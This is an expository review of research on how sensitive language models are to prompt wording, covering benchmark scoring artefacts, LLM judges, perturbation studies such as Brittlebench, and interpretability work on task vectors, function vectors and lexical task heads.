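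The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to wording, as many researchers expected them to be. Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models with 12 prompts on four benchmarks. The largest Llama 3 model was the least sensitive, but within the Qwen1.5 family sensitivity was similar from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Adding one worked example to the prompt made all the Qwen models they tested less sensitive. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared ten small models of 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters and found that the spread in accuracy across prompts did not shrink with size. On SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive or negative, the spread was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 91.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

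A spread of 91.6 points means that the worst accuracy was at most 8.4 percent. Random guessing would get about half the reviews right, so a model that couldn't interpret the question should have scored much higher. More probably, its answers were not in a form the scoring software could read, or one prompt led it to swap the two labels.

### Flaw or artefact?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that scoring problems of this kind explain much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

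Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by log-likelihood. Software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. This can mislead when the template asks for a reply that doesn't start with an option label. One of the 12 templates asked for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option". A model about to write that sentence gives a high probability to "I" and very little to any of the labels, so the differences between the labels may reveal little about what it would have chosen. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that log-likelihood scores also depend on how the options are phrased.

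Benchmarks with open-ended questions usually score the model's text by comparing it with a reference answer. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, is scored by counting shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference is "50 years".

Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with a judge, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer and decides whether the two answers match. Their judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, its mean accuracy was 90 percent and the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but twelve values with so small a standard deviation cannot lie that far apart.)

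The judge had a similar effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, so the lower sensitivity is not simply due to improvements in newer models. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy fell from 14.1 points to 1.8. Its mean accuracy rose from 37 to 56 percent, so the older scoring method had counted many correct answers as wrong.

The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order under two templates and $-1$ when the order is reversed. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates.

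| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | not available | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the order of the four open models still depended heavily on the template. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 for that benchmark includes the three commercial models. A ranking is easier to preserve when some models are much stronger than others, so comparing the same four models is fairer. On MATH, the judge made no difference because the conventional software already recognised equivalent formulas. Scores can therefore be stable without a language model as judge, as long as the scoring accepts every correct answer.

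### What a judge can hide

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The students' grades agreed closely with the judge's, except on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed less with one another. For 73 percent of the questions, the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, the share was 52 percent.

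Hua and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that for more than a quarter of the questions, whether a model answered correctly depended on the template. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

The students' marks also provide an estimate of how often a single change of template matters. Fleiss' kappa, the paper's measure of agreement, was 0.81 across all the questions, which means that pairs of templates disagreed 19 percent as often as they would have by chance. For right-or-wrong answers, chance disagreement cannot exceed one half, so the pairs disagreed less than 10 percent of the time, which puts PSS below 0.1. For GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.16. Rewording a question once will seldom turn a right answer into a wrong one, though a user who tries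 a dozen wordings will quite often find one that does.

The judge also ignores the form of the answer, because it is instructed to consider only the final choice. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example where the form matters. The prompt described a patient with a lung disease and asked for a diagnosis in a data format with a field named "answer". After a small change of vocabulary, the model still gave the correct diagnosis but named the field "My answer is". The new name would make no difference to a doctor, but a program that looks for the "answer" field would not find it.

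The overall results of the healthcare study are weaker evidence. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2 percent to 96.1 percent after changes to vocabulary and to 94.2 percent after changes to sentence structure. The study's conclusion gives very similar figures but calls them accuracy. The other scores mostly measure how similar the responses were to reference answers, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such scores can miss a negation. Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. One replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope". The study supports the claim that rewording can make older models break a required format, but it cannot show how often rewording changes a diagnosis.

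When a language model judges the answers, its own prompt and errors can affect the measured sensitivity. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge score across templates was 2.0 points when it marked its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how the wording of a judge's instructions, such as "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge", relates to the agreement between different judge models. An inconsistent judge makes the tested model look less stable than it is, while one that is too lenient may accept different answers as the same and make the model look more stable.

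### Separating wording from chance

Deployed models usually sample their tokens at random, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, however the question is worded. Across 12 prompts with one run each, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 13 points and a PSS of 0.32. Real models are more consistent than that on most questions, but a single run per prompt is still not enough to separate the effect of wording from chance.

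The remedy is to run the same prompt repeatedly and compare the two kinds of variation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) defines them separately for each model and question:

$$\sigma_{\text{seed}} = \mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{10}), \qquad \sigma_{\text{prompt}} = \mathrm{std}(r'_1, \ldots, r'_{30}).$$

One measure of variation is the standard deviation of ten responses to the same prompt with different random seeds. Another is the standard deviation over 30 wordings at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 percent of the variance in outputs on creative tasks to differences between runs of the same model.

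The prompts must also ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants to keep the same task, answer format and level of reasoning. Many template studies do not meet this standard because their templates use different answer formats.

Wording can also appear to matter because a test has too few questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used the American law school admission test to evaluate eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The three prompts were a bare question, detailed instructions with an expert persona, and an order to reply with a single letter. On an official test of 77 questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53, 60 and 70 percent, a statistically significant difference. On 1,037 questions from other tests,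 the same model scored 63, 62 and 63 percent.

On the larger set, GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8 percent. Ku's statistical test confirmed that each model's scores differed by less than 2 points. However, scores this close to 100 percent have little room to vary, and the smaller models, which scored around 60 percent, did not pass the same test.

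*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested the effect of paraphrasing on questions that have no correct answer. Each asks what a model would attend to first, for example a dog in a waterproof coat or a watercolour painting when both are out in the rain. The researchers ran 262 paraphrased questions four times each on four models and found no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living subject first.

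### Results for recent commercial models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements. It altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. Word-level changes included typing errors, extra spaces and split words. Padding added characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation added a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation. For paraphrases, GPT-4o reworded the questions. The table shows how many points of accuracy were lost between the original prompt and the worst variant of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

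| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. This result may understate the models' sensitivity to wording because, as Romanou and colleagues point out, a language model's paraphrase can standardise a question and make it easier. But the figures for the worst variant may overstate the effect of wording, since each prompt was run only once and the lowest of several results reflects bad luck as well as bad wording.

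GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points is hard to reconcile with the steadiness that Ku found. The two studies used different benchmarks, and GPT-5 scored close to perfect on Ku's. Ku also used GPT-5's normal reasoning setting, while Romanou and colleagues used the minimum. Reasoning may account for only part of the gap. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step about questions with typing errors, missing words or extra spaces, its average loss shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

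Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the right-or-wrong results into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\bar{Y}_i\big)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(Y_i(p))\big]}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of prompts with which the model answers question $i$ correctly. The first part is large when the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large when it gets the same question right with some prompts and wrong with others. For the invented Model A, all the variance lies between questions, and for Models B and C it all lies between prompts. In the real tests, differences between prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, which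 cannot be separated from chance using single runs.

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Even a swap of two adjacent models counts as a change, so the correlations between the rankings are more informative. For prompts without examples, they ranged from about 0.65 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks to about 0.9 for split words or extra spaces around punctuation.

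### The sensitivity that better scoring leaves

Typing errors are the strongest candidate for a real weakness. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10 percent of the words, either replacing one character with a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. Wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks by 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points. GPT-5.4 was tested on only 100 questions per benchmark, but four open models tested on 1,000 questions each also lost accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 84.5 percent on school mathematics problems to 70.6 percent with wrong keys and 56.9 percent with swapped letters.

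Fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on the open models, even though they lengthened the prompt. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between fillers and misspellings to the way text is split into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelled one breaks into rare fragments. In a further test, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they damaged the parts of a problem that mattered for the answer, and by 2.5 points when they damaged an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The scoring was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the gap in accuracy.

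Some of the loss in accuracy occurs because the errors change the problem itself, which does not count as prompt sensitivity. If an error turns 12 into 21, the problem has a new correct answer, and a model that solves the new problem is marked wrong. When the swapped characters were in a number, 77 percent of the previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33 percent when they were elsewhere, so altered numbers cannot account for the whole effect.

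The order of the alternatives in a question can also matter under fair scoring. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, with the rivers in both orders, and left out invalid replies. They also asked for each river's length, to see which answer a model's own knowledge implied. In most of the small and mid-sized models, the order of the names influenced the choice more than that knowledge did. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it favoured. The largest models relied more on what they knew, and step-by-step reasoning moved all of them in that direction. Shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect on the reasoning models that Ku tested.

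Better scoring thus removes much of the large variation between templates, and a capable model's average accuracy varies little between clean paraphrases. But a user who asks a question once gets one answer, not an average. On the hardest benchmark that Hua and colleagues had people grade, the same model answered nearly half of the questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others.

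## How does a model recognise the task in a prompt, and why do some wordings fail?

For simple requests, such as naming a country's capital, some of a model's attention heads write an encoding of the task, called a task representation, into the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and later components use it to find the answer. In small and mid-sized open models, failed prompts tend to produce a weaker representation of the intended task than successful prompts, and some failed prompts also activate the representation of a different task. Strengthening the intended task's representation fixes some failed prompts, but many still fail.

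### Task vectors

The first evidence came from prompts that demonstrate a task without naming it. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that early layers condense the examples into one vector and later layers apply that vector to the query, here "Corn". An ordinary run cannot test this idea, because attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query.

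They therefore split the run in two. First they put a dummy query, such as "Plum", after the examples and saved the final arrow's residual stream at a middle layer as the task vector. Then they gave the model only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's residual stream at the same layer with the task vector. The later layers had no examples to attend to, so any information about the task had to come from the vector. On 18 tasks with one-token answers, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without the vector, they reached only 10 to 20 percent.

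A task vector can override the examples in the context. In one case, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of giving the next letter of the alphabet and inserted the vector from a capitalisation task. The model capitalised the letter 77 percent of the time.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads. They began with prompts that contained correct examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and averaged each head's output at the last token. Next they shuffled the answers, so that Japan might appear with Santiago, and ran the model again. In these runs they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose:

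$$\text{effect}(a) = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled examples},\ a := \bar{a}_t) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled examples}).$$

Here $\bar{a}_t$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. If the right answer had a probability of 0.10 with shuffled examples and 0.25 after the replacement, the head would score 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over many tasks and took the highest-scoring heads as a set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

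$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_t.$$

For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the set contained 10 of the model's 448 heads.

To test a function vector, they added it to the last token's residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, in percent, counting only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. A score of 100 would therefore mean that the vector fully made up for the lack of proper examples.

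| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | Query alone | Query alone and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

Choosing the heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead averaged GPT-J's whole residual stream at one layer and added that average, accuracy on prompts containing only the query rose to only 9.5 percent.

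The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector added, it produced "tous les jours". Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to act on the vector to produce the answer.

Todd and colleagues tried to interpret the vectors by using the model's unembedding matrix to convert them into words. The country–capital vector gave the names of capitals, and the antonym vector gave words such as "negate", but the English-to-French vector gave nonsense. Even where the words made sense, they did not capture everything the vector did. When they built a new antonym vector that matched the original only on its 100 most probable words, accuracy was 4.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the original.

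### Do instructions and examples use the same heads?

A prompt can also state the task outright, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found that function vectors from such instructions come mostly from different heads than function vectors from lists of examples, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt produce different representations of the task.

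An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that gave no information about the task. They used token sequences sampled from the model, natural text and instructions for other tasks. The rest of the procedure stayed the same. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on queries without instructions from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

However, the 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions and the 20 for examples shared only 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The larger models have 1,024 heads each, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. The overlap is well above chance, but most of the heads differ.

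Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using the heads found with one kind of prompt and the activations from the other. Heads found with instructions usually worked better with activations from examples than the reverse combination. The researchers concluded that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part when the model learns from examples, and that learning from examples may be the more basic ability. Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding either alone. They took this as a sign that the two carry different information, but this evidence is weaker because in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

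The different baselines may explain part of the difference between the heads. The baseline for examples, such as a list of countries with shuffled capitals, still shows that the answer should be a capital, whereas the baseline for instructions, a random passage, doesn't. A head that signals "the answer is a city" could therefore score highly in the test with instructions and poorly in the test with examples, even if active in both. The effect of instructions was also spread over more heads, so the top 20 captured less of it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed.

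Different heads can also play similar roles. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared six instruction-following tasks and found that the top-ranked heads and neurons overlapped little across tasks, although the roles of attention and MLPs were broadly similar in all six.

### Lexical task heads

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation that instructions and examples share. They studied 13 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms, forming plurals and naming the company behind a product. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to a factor of 4 between prompts. The largest gap they highlight was in Llama-3.1-8B, between prompts asking for antonyms of the same words.

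They decoded the output of each attention head into words with the logit lens, a method that applies the unembedding matrix to intermediate activations, here the output of a single head. If that output is $a$ and the row of the matrix for token $t$ is $u_t$, the token's score is

$$s_t = u_t \cdot a.$$

Suppose $a = (2, 1)$ and the rows for "cities", "Tokyo" and "companies" are $(1, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The scores are 3, 1 and $-1$, so the head decodes to "cities".

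Some heads turned out to decode to a description of the task. The table shows examples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompt | Head | Some of the top decoded words |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |
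| The antonym of push is | layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |
| narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push: | layer 13, head 22 | reverse, opposite |
| dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | layer 13, head 22 | multiple, extended |

The same head can serve several tasks and produces a different output for each. For the list of countries and capitals, the head cannot have copied "cities" from the prompt, because the list does not contain that word.

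Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. For each task, they listed descriptive terms, such as "city" and "capital". A head passes on a prompt if at least one of its top ten decoded tokens is on the list. It counts as a lexical task head for a prompt style (instructions or examples) if it passes on at least 10 percent of the prompts in that style.

Other heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, decode to the answer. Their definition is the same, except that the correct answer replaces the list of terms. In the example, a retrieval head's top tokens would include "Tokyo". A model associates Japan with many things, including Tokyo, the Japanese language and kimonos, and the task determines which of them is the answer.

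The definition of a lexical task head is loose. A head can qualify even if it decodes to a relevant term on only one prompt in ten, and stricter thresholds leave fewer heads. Some of the terms accepted as descriptions of a task are also broad, such as "ones" for making plurals and "game" for naming an athlete's sport. A head that copied the word "city" from an instruction would pass too, but only for prompts that contain the word. Yang and colleagues found similar heads when they had three other language models write the lists of terms. The logit lens could still miss heads that encode a task in a form that doesn't translate into words.

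### Evidence for a shared representation

On average, 73 percent of the lexical task heads for a task appeared with both instructions and examples, counting only prompts the model answered correctly. Davidson and colleagues found a small overlap, but the two studies selected heads by different criteria, so their results are compatible. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lexical task heads and the top 20 function vector heads were mostly different. A model may therefore represent one task in at least two ways at once, one of which depends more on how the prompt presents the task.

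Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the shared heads affect the model's answers. They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for a task, so that information about any particular answer would largely cancel out. They then scaled these averages and patched them into prompts that contained only a query, such as "Japan:", and that the model had answered wrongly. Averages from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples improved the answers by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many of these heads.

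Patching recovered between 10 and 90 percent of task performance, depending on the task. The lexical task heads could therefore supply almost all the missing task information for some tasks, but for others most of it must depend on something else. Yang and colleagues accept that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions also had lexical task heads. For most tasks they had fewer of these heads than the fine-tuned versions, but the two sets largely overlapped and had comparable effects. Fine-tuning therefore seems to extend a mechanism the original model already has.

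### Weak activation

Yang and colleagues found that successful prompts activated more of the shared lexical task heads than failed prompts did, and activated them more strongly on average, as measured by the length of the heads' output vectors. These results fit the explanation that prompts fail because they activate the heads too weakly. When the activation is weak, the model may answer with something only loosely associated with the question. For example, when asked who produced the "Bluesmobile", a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, a model sometimes named the film instead of the manufacturer, Dodge.

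The same measure may help explain why extra examples in a prompt improve accuracy. As Yang and colleagues added examples, more lexical task heads became active and their outputs grew stronger. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output. But this is only a correlation. Many things in the model change as the prompt gets longer, and any of them could have improved the answers.

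A stronger test is to change the activations and keep the prompt fixed. Yang and colleagues took prompts that had failed, replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with their averages from successful prompts, and scaled these up. Some prompts then produced the right answer. The prompts had been chosen for having zero accuracy, so any disturbance could only raise the score or leave it unchanged, but the earlier control with a related task makes a purely random effect unlikely. Many prompts still failed even at the best scaling factor. On this evidence, weak lexical task heads can cause some failures but not all of them.

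As Yang and colleagues scaled up the lexical task heads in this repair, more retrieval heads decoded to the correct answer, and those heads added more to its score. They describe the task representation as a filter that narrows the many facts associated with "Japan" to the one needed to answer the prompt. The experiment shows that the lexical task heads influence retrieval, but it doesn't show how. The influence could pass through the MLPs in between.

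Some lexical task heads cannot work this way. For example, one of the heads that decode to "French" in translation prompts is in the model's last layer, so it cannot affect any retrieval head. It may only make French words, or the word "French" itself, more likely as the next token.

### Competing tasks

A prompt can also fail because it activates the wrong task. Yang and colleagues give the example "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name the producer, but North Korea could be either the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile or its country of origin. The model answered with a country, "America". Compared with clear examples, ambiguous ones like this activated fewer lexical task heads for producers, and the outputs of those heads were weaker, while the heads for countries responded more strongly.

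They found the same pattern in a task with lists of numbers. In the clear version, the examples were $[2,5] \to 2$ and $[3,4] \to 4$, so the rule had to be "choose the even number", and the model got 94 percent of the answers right. In the ambiguous version, the second example was $[4,3] \to 4$, so both examples also fit the rule "choose the first number", and accuracy fell to zero.

The second result is less of a failure than it seems from the score. Both rules fit every example in the ambiguous version, so choosing the first number is a reasonable guess that counts as wrong only because the researchers chose the other rule. The model's answer to the Bluesmobile prompt is a real error, because only the producer reading fits both examples. Apple is the producer of Siri, not its country.

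Research on function vectors suggests how a model weighs such examples against each other. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea, mainly on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one example and the query, which gave a separate function vector $v_i$ for each example. The function vector of the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of these:

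$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

When one set of weights was fitted for many prompts at once, the weighted sum still accounted for at least 87.5 percent of the variation on average. Inserting this sum into the model also recovered most of the effect of the true vector.

Wang and colleagues then mixed ambiguous and clear examples in a ratio of two to one. If the task is to capitalise words, for example, the pair "Rome: Rome" is ambiguous because it also fits copying. The function vector heads gave more attention to the clear examples. This preference depended on the examples' keys. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones, and attention again depended mainly on position.

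The preference was stronger when the examples could attend to one another. In an unmodified model, each example's activations contain information from earlier examples by the time the function vector heads read them. When this exchange was blocked, the heads spread their attention more evenly over the clear and ambiguous examples, and the function vectors were less effective. The exchange improved the function vectors most consistently by changing where the heads attended, and less consistently by changing what they copied.

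A model can therefore partly correct for ambiguous examples if the prompt also contains clear ones. The ambiguous number lists contained no clear examples. The Bluesmobile prompt did contain one, but Wang and colleagues measured function vector heads, while Yang and colleagues measured lexical task heads. Function vector heads could favour the clear example without preventing lexical task heads from responding to the misleading one.

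### Longer tasks and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that have one-word answers and are easy to describe in a word. Yang and colleagues began to study harder tasks, using three that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. They found separate heads for each step, and activating both sets recovered 12 to 50 percent of performance.

They also tested code generation on 164 programming problems. Some heads decoded to "Python" and others to "JavaScript". When the researchers activated the Python heads with a moderate scaling factor, the model switched from JavaScript to Python 90 percent of the time. In the printed example, the model still wrote JavaScript at a factor of 1, wrote Python code inside JavaScript comments at a factor of 6, and repeated the word "Python" at a factor of 10. So the heads can influence long answers, but the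 change took an activation several times stronger than the unscaled one. An ordinary change of wording may never alter the heads' output by that much.

The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, but the reported patching results cover only those up to 30 billion. The method needs white-box access, so it can't be used on most commercial models. Typing errors reduced those models' accuracy the most, but that loss may have a different cause. A model can recognise a misspelled mathematics problem as mathematics and still misread one of the quantities.

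## Do prompts with the same meaning converge inside the model?

Prompts with the same meaning converge only partly. In a model's middle layers, paraphrased sentences relate to one another in much the same way as the originals do, but the distance between two rewordings of a question can keep growing until the last layer. One proposal is that this growth causes prompt sensitivity, but the evidence is too weak to establish that. Measurements with a different method show that rewording a prompt greatly changes how its words combine to produce an answer, even when the answer stays the same. These changes are smaller in larger and fine-tuned models.

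### Why rewordings might converge

A model could give the same answer to two wordings of a question by first mapping both to nearly the same activation. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, set two conditions for this. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are paraphrases and $x_3$ means something else, the activation for $x_1$ should be close to the one for $x_2$ and far from the one for $x_3$. The second condition rules out a model that maps every prompt to the same vector.

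Researchers have proved that distinct prompts almost always give distinct activations, even when they mean the same thing. Dasgupta and colleagues suppose that changes of wording move the activation mostly along some directions and changes of meaning along others. If the wording directions don't affect later layers, two paraphrases can have very different activations and still produce the same answer.

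In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) based their expectation on image recognition. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-101, and found that pictures of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. They then tested whether rewordings of a prompt cluster the same way in language models.

### A bound on the change in the answer

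Let $f(h)$ be the log probability of the right answer as a function of the activation $h$ at some layer, and let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the activations for two wordings. If $h_1$ is close to $h_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(h_1) - f(h_0) \approx \nabla f(h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(h_0)$ lists how fast the log probability changes with each entry of the activation. A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine lies between $-1$ and 1, so

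$$|f(h_1) - f(h_0)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla f(h_0) \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert.$$

Suppose the gradient is $(0.1, 0)$ and the activations differ by $(3, 4)$. The first-order change is 0.3, and the bound is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. If the activations differed by $(0, 5)$ instead, the bound would still be 0.5, but the first-order change would be zero.

### Growing distances

Liu and Chu tested 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series. They drew 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and put every question into the 12 templates that Zhuo and colleagues used. They also drew 500 open-ended instructions from a fifth dataset.

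In Llama-3.2-3B, on ARC-Challenge science questions, the distance between rewordings rose from close to 0 in the early layers to about 70 at the end. The gradient shrank with depth, but the bound still rose in all the models. Liu and Chu concluded that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them.

Liu and Chu also edited a single template in several ways. They compared distances, because the bound is proportional to the distance when $h_0$ is fixed. Moving the instruction from the end of the template to the front had more effect than changing a word or two within it. Among edits to the rest of the prompt, typing errors usually produced the largest distances, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. The effect of swapping in a synonym near the start or end depended on the model. They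 also compared synonyms with edits that shift or reorder tokens, but their main text and appendix report opposite results.

Within each model series, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, which measures how often switching between two templates changes whether the model gets a question right. However, each series had only two or three model sizes, and both quantities may simply vary with size.

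### Problems with the argument

The answer may change only slightly even when the bound is high. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so the first-order change would be about one fiftieth of the bound.

The rise of the bound with depth is also weaker evidence than it looks. For any two prompts, the change in the answer's log probability is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from, so a rising bound cannot mean that the change itself is growing. Either the later bounds are looser, or the early ones are too low to be valid.

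The distances in early layers may well be too low. Liu and Chu represent each prompt by one vector per layer, apparently that of its last token. In an early layer, this vector contains little information about the rest of the prompt, so the answer also depends on the other tokens' activations. If both prompts end with "Answer:", their last tokens have the same embedding, so the distance starts at zero.

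The Taylor expansion is also a problem because its error grows with the square of the distance between the activations. Liu and Chu justify the expansion by assuming that prompts with similar meanings have nearby activations, but then report that the activations move far apart. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. A bound that holds at any distance would have to use the largest gradient on the line between the two activations, not the gradient at one end.

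A distance of 70 is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the vectors are. For two vectors of length $r$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert = r\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}.$$

Two vectors of length 350 that point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98, are 70 apart. Two vectors of length 50 that are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.02, are also 70 apart. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors can grow longer with depth, and the distance between them can increase even while the angle shrinks. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled all vectors to length 1, which makes the largest possible distance 2. They evidently did not do this for the language models, so the two trends are not comparable.

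Activations can be farther apart in one model than in another and still point in more similar directions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared final-layer activations across slightly different prompt templates. In Mixtral-8x7B the activations were 139 apart with a cosine of 0.965, while in OLMo-7B they were 37 apart with a cosine of 0.793.

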